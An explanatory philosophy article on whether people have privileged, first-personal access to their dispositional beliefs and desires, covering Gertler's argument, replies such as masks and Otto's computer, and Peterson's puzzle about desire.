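# Privileged access to one's own dispositional mental states, and Gertler's case against it

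## Privileged access and dispositional states

In philosophy, self-knowledge usually means knowledge of one's own mental states, such as feelings, thoughts, beliefs and desires. Most philosophers since Descartes have thought that it differs markedly from knowledge of the outside world and of other people's minds, a difference usually called privileged access. Whether people have such access to all their mental states is a separate question, and the philosopher Brie Gertler has argued that it does not extend to the very large class that philosophers call dispositional.

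A woman with a toothache can say at once that she is in pain, without observing her own behavior, and a dentist who finds nothing wrong with the tooth has not shown that she feels no pain. She may answer just as quickly when asked whether she would return a lost wallet. But if asked how she knows, she will probably mention the purse she handed in last year, or say how ashamed she would feel if she kept the money, which is itself a guess about a situation she is not in. Her sister also remembers the purse, and may know her temptations better than she does.

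The pain is going on as she speaks. What she would do with the wallet depends on a situation that has not arisen and may never, and on what would influence her then, such as an unpaid bill or the chance that somebody is watching. This is a rough first explanation of why she seems able to answer only the question about pain more surely than anyone else could. A more precise explanation requires exact definitions of privileged access and of a dispositional state.

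### What privileged access requires

In *A Puzzle about Desire* (2017), a doctoral dissertation on how people know what they want, Jared Peterson says that a person has privileged access to a fact if and only if she knows it in a highly secure way and reaches that secure knowledge by a uniquely first-personal method. Peterson presents this as the common understanding of the term, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) also gives these two features as the usual account.

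By "highly secure" Peterson means close to certainty, or close to perfect reliability. He offers two versions because philosophers disagree about what turns a true belief into knowledge. Internalists, roughly, require a justification that the believer can access, such as an experience or a reason. Externalists require that the belief come from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can tell that it does. Peterson admits that "close to" is vague and sets no figure, but he does set a lower limit. If people can know things on evidence that leaves room for error, then knowing one's own state in that ordinary way is not enough for privileged access.

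The phrase "privileged access" comes from Gilbert Ryle, who used it in 1949 for a picture of the mind that he meant to attack. As Alex Byrne describes that picture in *Knowing What I Want*, people are constantly aware of everything that goes on in their minds, can inspect some of it by a kind of inner perception, and make no mistakes in doing either. Almost nobody now defends the whole picture. Byrne's own counterexample is Pam, who has her new officemate's name on the tip of her tongue but cannot recall it. She believes that his name is Andy, since otherwise we couldn't explain why the name comes back to her on the train home. But until she recalls the name, she is in no position to say that she has that belief.

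People can also ascribe to themselves attitudes they lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate, who believes she distrusts her mother because her therapist, whom she trusts, tells her so. The therapist is wrong, so Kate is mistaken about having this attitude and also misses the one she does have. Michaelian (2009), in *Reliabilism and Privileged Access*, lists other strong doctrines that have been called privileged access, including the ideas that no possible evidence could justify a person in giving up a belief about her own mind and that nobody else could have the standing to challenge it. Peterson's security condition commits him to neither. It allows a person to have privileged access to her thirst today even if the method she uses might very occasionally mislead her.

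To meet the condition on method, a method must be uniquely first-personal, meaning that other people cannot, even in principle, use it to learn the same fact. Peterson illustrates this with a man who wants a certain woman's affection. He might discover his desire by noticing that he stammers near her and goes out of his way to catch her eye, or a psychologist might tell him. Both are real ways of learning what he wants, but neither is uniquely first-personal, because his friends could use them to learn the same thing about him. Attending to an ache does meet the condition because, although anyone can do it, each person learns only about his own ache.

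Being better placed to know one's own mental states is therefore not sufficient for privileged access. Ryle thought that people know themselves in much the same way they know others, but have more evidence because they are always present when they act. They can also overhear their own silent monologues, which others can't, but Ryle saw nothing essentially private in this sort of eavesdropping. If he was right about all self-knowledge, people would be better placed than others to know their own states, but would not have privileged access on Peterson's definition.

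The phrase "in principle" also makes some strange cases relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection mentions telepathy and pairs of people whose brains are wired together. David Armstrong, who thought of introspection as the brain scanning its own states, accepted that one person's scanner could in principle pick up another person's states. On that view, the method is exclusive only because of how human brains happen to be connected, and a critic can object that this is not the exclusiveness the definition requires.

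### Security without an exclusive method, and the reverse

Byrne names the two conditions separately, using "privileged access" for the security of a person's beliefs about her own mind and "peculiar access" for her having a way of forming those beliefs that works only in her own case. He does not call the second "privileged" because a method may be exclusive to a person without being a good one. Peterson uses "privileged access" for access that meets both conditions, and Byrne notes that several other authors do too.

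A method of gaining knowledge can be exclusive to one person without being very secure. Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, describes a rule for learning about one's toes: try to wiggle them, and if you succeed, believe that they are wiggling. Nobody can use this rule to learn about anyone else's toes, yet the belief it produces may be no more certain than a belief, formed by looking, that someone else is wiggling hers. Byrne gives mental examples. People have their own way of telling that they are anxious or depressed, but they are not especially good at it, and a friend sometimes notices sooner.

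He also points to knowledge of one's own knowledge. Suppose someone knows that John Ford directed *The Searchers*. She can tell that she knows this without the sort of evidence she would need to tell that a colleague knows it, for instance that the colleague is a film enthusiast and that film enthusiasts know such things. Still, this belief about her own mind is less secure than her belief about the film, because it can be true only if Ford did direct the film and she also stands in the right relation to that fact.

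Conversely, a person can have secure knowledge about herself without an exclusive method of getting it, and an example need not involve mental states. A woman who stands beside a church knows that she is shorter than the church about as surely as she knows anything, yet everybody in the square can learn this fact about her in the same way she does.

Byrne and Peterson also differ over how secure privileged access must be. For Byrne, people have privileged access if their beliefs about their own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other people's. Suppose Jim, in his office cubicle, sees Pam come in with a wet umbrella and concludes that it is raining, but the rain stopped an hour ago. He is wrong about the weather but still knows that he believes it is raining. He can more easily be wrong about Pam's mental states. When she walks towards the kitchen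 at the time she usually has coffee, he thinks she wants some, but she has already had her coffee and wants a chocolate biscuit.

A person can come out ahead in a comparison of this kind even when he does badly. In *Introspection and Evidence*, Byrne imagines a beginner in astronomy who mistakes the pole star for Venus and is often wrong about whether he is seeing a planet. He would be even worse at judging whether the astronomer next to him was seeing one, since her eyes might be shut or her telescope might point somewhere else. His first-person position may still count as privileged by Byrne's standard, but it does not by Peterson's, because he is nowhere near certainty. The difference matters for the lost wallet case, because a woman may well be a better judge than her sister of what she herself would do with the wallet and still be far from certain.

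Peterson keeps the condition on method rather than replacing it with the simpler requirement that the knowledge be non-inferential, meaning not worked out from something else. Some philosophers hold that ordinary perception is also a highly reliable, non-inferential way of forming beliefs. If they are right, the simpler definition would give everyone in a room who sees a cup on the table privileged access to the cup.

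The simpler definition would also exclude theories worth considering. Byrne thinks that a person can learn that she believes it is raining by inferring this from the premise that it is raining. The inference is safe in her own case because she can draw it only if she believes it is raining. It does not work for other people's beliefs, because the rain alone is no reason to conclude that Pam believes it is raining. The proposed method is therefore both inferential and exclusive to one's own beliefs, and ruling it out by definition would mean rejecting it without examining it. Byrne accordingly wants to leave claims that self-knowledge is "direct", or that it rests on no evidence, until the end of the enquiry. Even if true, these claims would not guarantee security. He imagines a clairvoyant who picks the winners of horse races from names that simply pop into mind. The clairvoyant relies on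 no evidence and sometimes knows the winner, but may be wrong most of the time.

### Dispositions, stimulus conditions and manifestations

A dispositional state is one that makes a certain kind of conditional statement true of whoever is in it:

*If condition C held, S would do, think or feel M.*

C is the stimulus condition, which triggers the disposition, and M is the manifestation, which the disposition then produces. Philosophers call conditionals of this kind counterfactuals, because they concern what would happen in circumstances that need not be actual. The standard example is a fragile glass, which would break if someone knocked it off the table and which stays fragile through fifty years unharmed in a cupboard. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, applies the same form to people. Salt is soluble because it is apt to dissolve in water, and Carlos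 is disposed today to get angry at his car because he would probably get angry if it failed to start today.

Philosophers dispute how the state is connected to the counterfactual. Ryle and other empiricist-leaning philosophers held that for something to be soluble is just for it to be such that it would dissolve in liquid. Realists about dispositions answer that something in the substance, such as its crystalline structure, makes the counterfactual true. This structure is the disposition's categorical base, and for a mental disposition the obvious candidate is some state of the brain. Peterson takes neither side and relies only on the claim, which most parties accept, that having the disposition entails the counterfactual.

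Even that entailment needs a qualification, because the counterfactuals hold only when other things are equal. In Eric Schwitzgebel's example, Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge, and one would expect him to offer some to a thirsty guest. If he says nothing because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb, his silence does not count against his having the belief. But if he denies that he has any beer, and he is not lying, has understood the question and is under no pressure, the natural conclusion is that he does not realise it is there. Schwitzgebel doubts that any single principle could separate the excusable failures from those that count against the belief. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to know whether she has a disposition, because the counterfactual she has to assess depends on conditions that nobody can list in full.

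Mental dispositions are also rarely as simple as fragility. Ryle's example, which *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* takes up, is the belief that the ice is dangerously thin. Someone with this belief is ready to tell others so and to agree when they tell her, and one would expect endlessly many other things of her. Schwitzgebel sorts the manifestations of a belief into behaviour, conscious experience and changes of mind that don't quite fit either category. If Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, for example, he would be surprised to open it and find it empty, and he may conclude that there is beer in the house. A dispositional state can therefore affect thought and experience as well as outward behaviour.

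On a widely held view, desires are dispositions too. Peterson's example is a desire for a glass of Syrah. If wanting the wine is a disposition, then a person who wants it would, in the right conditions, act to get it, perhaps by ordering it or walking to the shop. The stimulus conditions include other beliefs, such as that she can easily get this wine and that drinking it will not kill her, and other desires, such as a desire for a pleasant experience. If one of these were different, she might not act, even though she wanted the wine just as much. Peterson remarks that it is hard to spell out the stimulus conditions for even the simplest desire.

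An occurrent state, by contrast, is a mental event or experience that is going on now, such as a toothache or the thought that it has begun to snow. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with Eve, who believes that birds are cute. While she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, the belief may be at the front of her mind, and so occurrent. For the rest of the week, as she does her accounts and sleeps, it is a standing or dispositional belief. Gertler compares occurrent judgments to wiggling toes, which can stop and start again, and observes that such judgments make up a tiny fraction of what a person believes at any moment. Philosophers disagree about whether they are beliefs at all. On Gertler's account, Schwitzgebel thinks that no occurrent state is a belief, while she herself stays neutral.

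Occurrent states are often manifestations of dispositional ones, so the two are easy to confuse. Eve's judgment about the sparrow may well come from her standing belief about birds. But a manifestation can have properties that the disposition lacks. Peterson's journal article *A puzzle about desire* compares this to broken glass, which is sharp, although the fragility that led to it is not. Similarly, a judgment may have a distinctive feel while the dispositional belief behind it has none. So a person who knows for certain that she is now having a certain thought must still establish which standing state, if any, it came from.

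### Three ways of being ready to say yes

Belief needs one more distinction, since a person can be ready to agree that something is so in quite different ways. The least disputed kind of dispositional belief is what Gertler calls an explicit dispositional belief. In her example, someone has such a belief that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark if she has at some time endorsed that content, has kept it in memory and can readily recall it.

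If we then ask her whether there are bicycles on the moon, she will say no almost as fast, although she has very likely never thought about it. She has no stored answer, so she infers one, too quickly to notice, from her other beliefs, perhaps that nobody lives there and that astronauts would have had no use for a bicycle in such weak gravity. Gertler says that a person has an implicit dispositional belief when she has never considered the matter but would quickly assent if she did, without acquiring any new evidence. It sounds natural to say that most adults have believed for years that there are no bicycles on the moon. Some philosophers refuse to count this as belief, and Gertler does not insist that it is.

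Finally, suppose that the woman is reading with her back to a window and has not noticed that it has started to rain. If someone asked her whether it was raining, she would turn round, look and say yes. She is disposed to form the belief that it is raining, but she does not yet believe it. The clause about new evidence in Gertler's definition distinguishes this case from the one about bicycles on the moon, because the woman needs new evidence to answer the question about rain, whereas she can answer the one about bicycles from what she already has in mind. In 1994, Robert Audi drew the general distinction between dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe, and held that dispositions to believe are not mental states.

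The same crude counterfactual is true in all three cases: if someone asked her, she would say yes, or no in the case of the bicycles. So a person cannot tell what she believes merely from the fact that she would give a certain answer. She has to know something about how she would come to give it. The same is true of wants. A man who would ask for the Syrah as soon as he saw it on the menu may have wanted it all afternoon, or he may start to want it only when he sees the menu.

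Most of a person's beliefs and desires are hard to place within these distinctions. By their nature they belong with the lost wallet, since having them is at least partly a matter of being disposed to do and feel certain things. But people report many of them as readily as they report a toothache. Nobody consults her own past conduct before she says that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark, or that she believes it is. Jim's word that he wants a cup of tea is, in Byrne's phrase, "pretty much unimpeachable", although a colleague might fairly wonder whether he really wants to run a paper company or to stay single for ever. Byrne explains that Jim earns this trust by what he does next. When there is tea, he drinks it and is visibly satisfied. This manifestation of the disposition bears out his report.

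One response is to confine privileged access to occurrent states. Kourken Michaelian restricts the versions he discusses in this way because even a person's current attitudes are presumably dispositional, and a claim of special access to them is plausible only for the occurrent ones. Gertler argues for the restriction in a 2011 book that Peterson quotes. She writes that a person does not seem able to learn what she would do or feel in a given situation by a uniquely first-personal method. Peterson accepts this conclusion and applies it to desire. He uses the case of a thirsty man stranded in the Nevada desert to make it plausible that people have privileged access to some of their desires, and he points out that this cannot be true if all desires are dispositional and Gertler is right.

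## Gertler's argument from counterfactuals

Gertler's *Self-Knowledge* (2011), an introduction to the philosophical debate, opens with everyday questions you can answer confidently, such as whether you would like milk in your coffee. But in her view, people have special authority, at most, about their current thoughts, sensations, experiences and attitudes. A close friend, she writes, may judge your character and motives more reliably than you do, and some psychological research suggests that people often misjudge their own emotional traits and dispositions.

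Findings about traits and motives don't settle whether people would know themselves better if they were more careful or more honest with themselves. Gertler also has a philosophical argument that does not depend on how careful anyone is. It concerns what a first-personal method could reveal about how a person would act or feel in a situation she is not in.

### From what one would do to what one can know

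Peterson quotes the core of the argument from page 73 of the book. Gertler observes that various factors shape what people would do or feel in given circumstances. She calls it "plausible" that "at least some of the factors" at work in situations people have not yet encountered are inaccessible to an exclusively first-personal method like introspection. With the steps Peterson supplies in his summary, the argument runs as follows.

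1. If a person is in a dispositional state, then, other things being equal, she would do, think or feel a certain thing if certain conditions held.
2. To know that she is in the state, she must know that this counterfactual is true of her.
3. Various factors shape what she would do or feel in those conditions, and it is plausible that an exclusively first-personal method does not reveal at least some of them.
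4. So it is plausible that she cannot know the counterfactual by an exclusively first-personal method alone.
5. So it is plausible that she cannot know by such a method alone that she is in the state.

In that case she has no privileged access to the state.

The argument is convincing in cases like that of the lost wallet. Suppose that being honest includes being disposed to return lost property. Whether a woman would return the wallet may depend on how strongly an empty street would tempt her, and she can't find that out by introspection because she is not being tempted now. Peterson suggests that she might have to rely on her past conduct, as her sister would. He adds, though Gertler does not stress this, that such reasoning may well give the woman knowledge, but not knowledge as secure as privileged access requires.

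The move from hidden factors to an unknowable counterfactual (from 3 to 4) requires the further assumption that a person can't learn how she would act by a first-personal method unless she can also learn by it which factors would determine how she acts. Gertler does not state this assumption in the sentences Peterson quotes, and it is open to challenge.

Peterson reports that Gertler contends, on pages 75 and 76, that most philosophers who argue about the scope of privileged access already place dispositional attitudes outside it. Some of the literature supports her. Annalisa Coliva, who defends first-personal self-knowledge against sceptics in *Self-Knowing Interpreters*, accepts that it does not extend to people's deep-seated and future dispositions, or to the dispositional side of their feelings and emotions.

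Other philosophers are harder to count among Gertler's supporters. Ram Neta, in *The nature and reach of privileged access* (2008), says many philosophers accept that a woman who now believes that her cat is sitting on her lap normally has privileged access to the fact that she believes it. Gertler can agree if the belief is a thought going through the woman's mind as she strokes the cat, but not if it is the standing belief that keeps her from getting up while she reads. Michael Smith, who holds that desires are dispositions to act, told Peterson that he would reject the claim that nobody has privileged access to any dispositional state. Gertler's view therefore seems to have fairly wide support when applied to character traits and future conduct, but much less when applied to ordinary beliefs and wants.

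### Knowing a state without knowing what it entails

People often know things without knowing everything that follows from them. A cook can know that there is water in the pan without ever having heard of hydrogen, even though there can't be water without hydrogen. Likewise, a small child seems to know that she wants a drink well before she can think about what she would do in hypothetical situations. If so, it is unclear why knowing that one has a desire should require knowing a counterfactual.

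In 1989, Paul Boghossian began a debate on a similar question with a puzzle about mental states whose nature depends partly on their relations to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a desire for lemonade, which consists partly in being disposed to go to the refrigerator if one believes there is lemonade in it. Boghossian considered whether someone might know that she is in such a state by inner observation, by inference, or on the basis of nothing. He argued that inner observation does not reveal relations, and that neither of the other two gives truly privileged access.

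Tyler Burge and John Heil rejected the puzzle's assumption that a person can recognise such a state only by identifying the relations that make it what it is. By analogy, a piece of paper is a ten-pound note because a bank issued it, but a shopkeeper recognises one at a glance without thinking about the bank. If people can recognise their desires in a similar way, they can say what they want without first working out any counterfactuals.

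The shopkeeper judges the note by its look, which is a reliable guide only while good forgeries are rare. Recognizing a desire in the same way would require some feature of the state, apparent to the person who has it, that reliably accompanies a disposition to act in the right way. Burge and Heil's point removes an obstacle to knowing one's desires, but on its own it leaves open what this feature would be and how reliable it is.

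How much their reply helps also depends on what a disposition is. If Ryle was right that wanting water is nothing more than the truth of a counterfactual, then someone who knows she wants water already knows the counterfactual, even if she would never put it in those words. A realist about dispositions can more easily say that a person could be aware of the state and ignorant of what it would lead to.

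Gertler could in any case rely on a weaker requirement. Suppose that a woman knows by introspection alone that she wants water, and also knows, as a general truth about wanting, that anyone who wants water would drink it in suitable conditions. She can conclude that she herself would drink it in those conditions. She would then have learned how she would act in situations she has never been in, just by introspecting and thinking about what wanting is. If that seems too easy, given all the factors that affect what people do, the most likely mistake is the assumption that she knew by introspection alone that she wanted water.

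A defender of introspection can reason in the opposite direction. The woman plainly knows that she wants water, so she can know this much about what she would do. Both sides accept that knowledge of the desire and knowledge of the counterfactual go together, but they disagree about whether the counterfactual is hard to know. That depends on what exactly she commits herself to by accepting it.

### Masks and finks

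A glass in thick padding is still fragile, although it would not break if someone dropped it. Philosophers say that the padding masks the fragility, because it stops the disposition from showing without removing it. A fink removes the disposition just when something would trigger it. A common example is a live wire with a sensor that cuts the current the instant anything touches it. The wire is live now, so it is disposed to give a shock, but nobody who touched it would get one.

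Desires can be masked or finkish. A thirsty man who thinks a glass of water is poisoned won't drink it. He still wants water, but his fear masks the desire. A finkish desire disappears when the person gets the chance to act on it. Suppose a husband wants to tell his wife about a debt, but the desire vanishes whenever she puts down her book to listen. While she reads, he wants to tell her, even though he wouldn't if she gave him the chance.

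Cases like these suggest a reply to Gertler. Perhaps many of the hidden factors that would shape a person's behaviour interfere with the desire and are not part of it. The thirsty man then needs to know only that he would drink if nothing such as fear, distraction or politeness got in the way. This looks much easier to know than what he would actually do on a particular occasion next week.

Peterson would describe the poisoned glass a little differently. As with the Syrah, he would count the belief that the drink is not deadly among the stimulus conditions. On that description, one of the conditions that would set off the man's desire is missing, so his fear does not mask anything. The choice between the two descriptions makes little difference here, since either way the relevant counterfactual is about a man who thinks the water is safe. The man can also tell that he fears poison as easily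 as he can tell that he is thirsty.

But a defender of Gertler can ask how the man knows which conditions count as normal. If "nothing gets in the way" means only that nothing stops him from drinking, then he knows only that he would drink unless something stopped him. That is also true of anyone who doesn't want water, if not wanting it counts as something that stops him. The claim is informative about this man in particular only if some explanations of his not drinking count as interference and others don't. Schwitzgebel, as we saw, doubts that any single principle could determine which ones count.

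People can often apply a list that they could not write down. Most people who call sugar soluble have no theory of normal conditions, yet they rightly do not count a lump that stays whole in a sealed jar as a counterexample. Sorting the explanations is harder in one's own case. Suppose a man says he wants to learn Danish but has not opened the textbook since March. He was tired, then he had visitors, then a cold. Perhaps each of these interfered with a real desire, or perhaps he has no such desire and would have found a reason every time. Attending more closely to how he feels about Danish will not settle the question, and his wife may be better at settling it than he is.

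Whether a factor counts as an interferer also depends on the disposition. An unpaid bill or an empty street can't count as interfering with a woman's honesty, because a disposition to return wallets only when there is no temptation to keep them is hardly honesty. With thirst, nearly everything that might keep a person from drinking is plainly irrelevant to whether they are thirsty, and so can count as an interferer. The reply from masks is therefore strongest for simple bodily wants and weakest for traits of character.

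### Hidden factors and predictable outcomes

Gertler assumes that a person must know the causes of an outcome in order to know the outcome, and so concludes from the hidden factors that the counterfactual is unknowable. That assumption is false in general, since a man can know that aspirin would ease his headache without knowing how aspirin works. But he knows this because aspirin has worked before or because a pharmacist told him, and his neighbours can learn it in the same way. To show that he has privileged access to what he would do, we would need a first-personal method that gives him the outcome directly. Deciding now what to do later may be such a method, since a decision is not a forecast from past conduct.

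Hidden causes do the most harm when they change without the person noticing. In *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, Owens (2014) describes a 1970 experiment in which Michael Storms and Richard Nisbett gave insomniacs a placebo. Those told that the pill would relieve their symptoms typically took longer than usual to fall asleep, and those told that it would worsen them fell asleep sooner. The experimenters had predicted this because they thought that people who still felt restless after a calming pill would conclude that their thoughts must be unusually troubling. The participants mentioned their thoughts when they explained how they had slept, but they denied that the pill had affected their sleep.

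If we take the result at face value, the participants did not know why they had lain awake, but they could still know that they had. Their ignorance would have mattered if somebody had asked them the evening before how they would sleep after taking a pill meant to calm them. They would probably have relied on how they usually slept, or on what they had heard about the pill, and been wrong. A person can ignore the hidden factors and still predict correctly as long as those factors stay the same, but she may have no first-personal way of telling whether they have.

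Peterson's general conclusion also goes further than Gertler's premise supports. Gertler finds it plausible that *some* factors are inaccessible to people in situations they have not yet encountered. To conclude that no one has privileged access to any dispositional state, one would have to add that every such state depends on hidden factors, and that these factors make enough difference to prevent first-personal knowledge of it. Hidden factors are unlikely to prevent a woman from knowing whether she would pull her hand away from a hot stove, although her sister can know this just as well.

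A more instructive exception is Declan Smithies's account of belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as nonstandard. According to Smithies, to believe something is to be disposed to judge that it is so when one consciously considers the question. A person can produce the stimulus condition at will by considering the question, and the manifestation is a conscious judgment. She can therefore trigger the disposition and observe her judgment instead of predicting it. If beliefs are dispositions of just this kind, they are much easier to know by a first-personal method than honesty is.

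But most accounts of belief include more than this, such as dispositions to act on what one believes and to be surprised if it proves false. The judgment a person makes when she considers the question is good evidence that she has these further dispositions, but it does not trigger them. Smithies can preserve privileged access to belief only by excluding them from belief, and a critic may think that he is then no longer talking about belief.

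Peterson concedes that his opponents could fairly call Gertler's defence too short. She does not discuss what desires are or ask whether some theories of self-knowledge explain access to dispositional states better than others. He thinks a longer defence can succeed, and he tries to give one by examining the leading theories in turn.

### Detecting the structure behind a disposition

The objections so far concern what a person must know about her counterfactuals, but a realist about dispositions might argue that she doesn't need to know them. Some philosophers hold that a disposition is identical with its categorical base, so that a sugar cube's solubility is its crystalline structure. Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, notes a similar idea among functionalists, who take a belief to be whatever occupies a certain causal role, even if the belief also has dispositional properties.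 If a desire for water is a structure in the brain, and people have some inner way of detecting what is in their brains, then perhaps they can detect the desire itself without knowing the counterfactuals.

Peterson grants the identity for the sake of argument and still rejects the conclusion. We can see that a sugar cube is white and hard-edged, but not the crystalline structure that makes it soluble. The structure behind a desire would presumably be a very complex property of the brain, and he finds it incredible that inner awareness reveals such properties. He remarks that neuroscience would be much easier if it did.

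This reply is inadequate as it stands. Suppose that pain is a brain state, as many philosophers believe. Then anyone who attends to a pain detects a brain state, but this does not make neuroscience any easier, because she is aware of the state only as something that hurts. Similarly, a person might detect the structure behind a desire without detecting it *as* a structure of neurons. Peterson's remark about neuroscience counts against the idea that introspection gives us a description of the brain, but it leaves open whether we are aware of a brain state under some other description.

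The comparison with sugar supports him in another way. Someone who has never seen sugar in water cannot discover that it dissolves just by looking at a cube. She has to know what things of that kind do. Similarly, even if a woman could detect the structure that disposes her to drink, she would not know that it was a desire for water unless she also knew what it would lead her to do. She would still need the counterfactual, or else a reliable mark of the sort that Burge and Heil's reply requires.

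There may also be no single structure to detect. Owens quotes Stephen Stich's suggestion that a mind might keep "two sets of books", with one set of belief-like states producing what a person says and another producing what she does. Detecting the states behind her sincere statements would then tell her little about how she would act. Owens goes further and argues that when we ascribe a belief or a desire to somebody, we describe her whole pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel, rather than an internal state. If he is right, it is a mistake to look for the desire inside her, even if everything about her is physical. The attempt to reach the disposition through its base therefore depends on a disputed view of what mental states are, and even on that view it does not show how a person could tell what she had detected.

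### Otto's computer

In a guest post for the Brains blog, a website on the philosophy of mind, Gertler described how people might know their own dispositional beliefs by a method that nobody else can use. She wrote the post some years after she set out the argument, or possibly in the same year. It has no date, but *Introducing Brie Gertler*, the blog's announcement of her visit, mentions the 2011 book, so she cannot have written the post much before the book came out.

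Gertler, in *Privacy and dispositional beliefs*, begins with an example from Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to store facts that other people keep in memory, such as that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of what makes it true that Otto believes this, since he always has the notebook with him, trusts what he reads in it, and wrote the fact down because he once accepted it.

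Gertler thinks a notebook is too primitive for the purpose. It does not update automatically when Otto learns something new. It also has no effect on his behaviour until he reads it, and then the resulting thought seems to explain what he does better than the entry does. For example, if he misread "53rd Street" as "58th Street", he would set off for 58th Street.

She therefore gives him better equipment. In her version, set in the future, Otto is a neuroscientist who learns in middle age that he will probably develop the disease. He sets up a powerful computer at home and links it to his brain by satellite. The computer continuously scans his brain, automatically stores new information, and keeps everything up to date. When Otto needs to know where the museum is, the computer either causes him to think of the address or simply steers him towards 53rd Street.

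Suppose the address is in the computer and Otto believes, partly for that reason, that the museum is on 53rd Street. He can find out that he believes it by asking himself where the museum is. The computer detects the question and supplies the answer, and Otto thinks, "that's right, the MoMA is on 53rd St!" This thought is about the museum, so it isn't yet knowledge of what he believes. But he may infer from it that he had the belief all along. On a different account of self-knowledge, the thought may justify him in ascribing the belief to himself simply because such thoughts reliably indicate such beliefs. Other people have to ask him, or find the address in the computer and check that the computer is connected to his brain in the right way.

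Otto's stored belief is private in Gertler's sense, since nobody else can use his method. She argues that this is only because Otto alone can directly activate the belief, so that it is expressed in a conscious thought, and he alone has a first-personal way of recognising that thought. The privacy of the belief therefore derives from the privacy of the thought. The same would be true, she adds, if Otto linked his computer to a huge database on the internet. Information in such a database would hardly be on the mental side of any deep divide between the mind and everything else, so she concludes that privacy can't be what creates a deep divide.

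Gertler may seem to have taken back the conclusion of her book. When a reader of the blog pressed her, she replied that Otto's method may derive from his way of knowing his occurrent states, but that it still seems "exclusively first-personal". In the same exchange she described her thesis as saying that only occurrent states are private. These remarks are consistent only if she means by the second that nothing else is private in its own right. And if there is an exclusively first-personal method for learning about some stored beliefs, even a derivative one, then it is too strong to say that there is no such method for any dispositional state.

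Much of her denial still holds. Otto has no direct access to the stored belief, because he reaches it only through a thought that it produces. His method is also only partly first-personal, because he has to rely on the general fact that thoughts like this one come from stored beliefs, which anybody can know. So one may say, as in the last step of the argument, that a first-personal method *alone* does not tell him what he believes. Peterson argues that when people infer something from inner promptings, only their access to the evidence is first-personal, not the inference.

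Gertler also does not claim that Otto's access is highly secure. The thought might misrepresent what the computer holds, just as Otto could misread his notebook. With the database connected, the computer could also fetch an address that Otto had never come across, and he could not tell from the thought alone whether he had believed it before he asked. Gertler sets aside whether he must have accepted the information earlier, arguing that this concerns the past, whereas privacy concerns what he can find out from now on. But it matters for security if Otto wants to know what he already believed. Gertler makes a related complaint about the transparency method, that it may produce a new belief when it was supposed to reveal an old one.

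Even a thought retrieved from storage may be a poor guide to a person's other dispositions. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* discusses someone who sincerely declares that all races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. If he questioned himself, as Otto does, his answer would be clear and sincere. Schwitzgebel thinks that this person judges that the races are equal but neither quite has nor quite lacks the dispositional belief. Otto's judgments about museum addresses are less likely to differ from his dispositional beliefs in this way, so his access to those beliefs may be very reliable in practice, but its reliability depends on what the beliefs are about and how well the computer works.

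The method also has a narrower range than the example suggests. Otto can trigger his belief about the museum by asking himself a question, and the result is a thought he is aware of. The woman who wonders about the lost wallet can ask herself a question too, but it would take a wallet on the pavement to trigger her honesty or show its absence. A thirsty man is somewhere between the two. He can think of water and notice at once how much the thought attracts him, but if wanting water consists in being disposed to go and get it, he has not yet observed what makes his state a desire.

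## Thirst in the Nevada desert and three incompatible claims about desire

Carson's car breaks down in a little-travelled part of Nevada during a heat wave, so he sets off on foot to find help. On the way he runs out of water, becomes almost unbearably thirsty, and judges that he wants water.

Peterson uses this case to make it plausible that people have privileged access to some of their desires. Carson's knowledge of what he wants seems highly secure, because it is hard to think of anything that would persuade him he was mistaken. It also seems to come from a uniquely first-personal method. He doesn't have to notice himself shaking the empty bottle or be told what he wants, whereas a companion might have to rely on such evidence.

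Peterson claims only that this is initially plausible. In *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, Bilgrami (2010) says that "privileged access" expresses an intuition that self-knowledge is somehow more direct and less prone to error than other knowledge, and he warns that the intuition may need qualifying or even revising. Carson's desire fits the intuition unusually well because it is strong, simple and closely connected with a bodily need. Such a favourable example is fair because the claim is only about some desires, so one good case would establish it.

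### Why the claims conflict

Peterson's puzzle consists of three claims, each of which he thinks plausible on its own.

1. All desires are dispositional states.
2. People have privileged access to some of their desires.
3. People do not have privileged access to any dispositional state.

Claim 1 is strict dispositionalism. Claim 3 rests on Gertler's argument that nobody can learn by a first-personal method alone what she would do in a situation she has not yet faced.

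Suppose all three claims are true. By claim 2, someone has privileged access to at least one of his desires, say Carson's desire for water. By claim 1, that desire is a dispositional state. By claim 3, Carson does not have privileged access to it. So he both has and lacks privileged access to the same desire, which is impossible.

Any two of the claims can be true together. If every desire is a disposition and people have a special way of detecting a few of their dispositions, only claim 3 is false. If every desire is a disposition and people always learn what they want from evidence that others could use, only claim 2 is false. And if some desires are felt episodes, such as cravings, people might have privileged access to those but not to any dispositions, in which case only claim 1 is false.

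The derivation assumes that knowing one wants water is the same as knowing one has the relevant disposition. This is open to doubt even if the desire *is* the disposition. Lois Lane knows that Superman can fly, but not that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. To rule out a similar reply about Carson, we have to read claim 3 as denying privileged access to a dispositional state under any description, including "wanting water". This is stronger than the claim that nobody knows first-personally what they would do.

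Some ways of refuting claim 3 would not explain how people know their own desires. Suppose Smithies is right that beliefs are just dispositions to judge, and that people have privileged access to them. Claim 3 would then be false and the contradiction would disappear, but we would be no closer to understanding how Carson knows that he wants water. Peterson calls this way out irrelevant and blocks it by replacing claim 3 with a narrower claim, that people do not have privileged access to desires if desires are dispositional states. The narrower claim and strict dispositionalism together still contradict the claim that people have privileged access to some desires. Privileged access to beliefs would help only if the same method of access also worked for desires.

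### Why philosophers take desires to be dispositions

The most popular account of desire connects it with action. In a 2004 book, Timothy Schroeder described a version of it that Peterson adopts as his main example:

*To desire that P is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about that P.*

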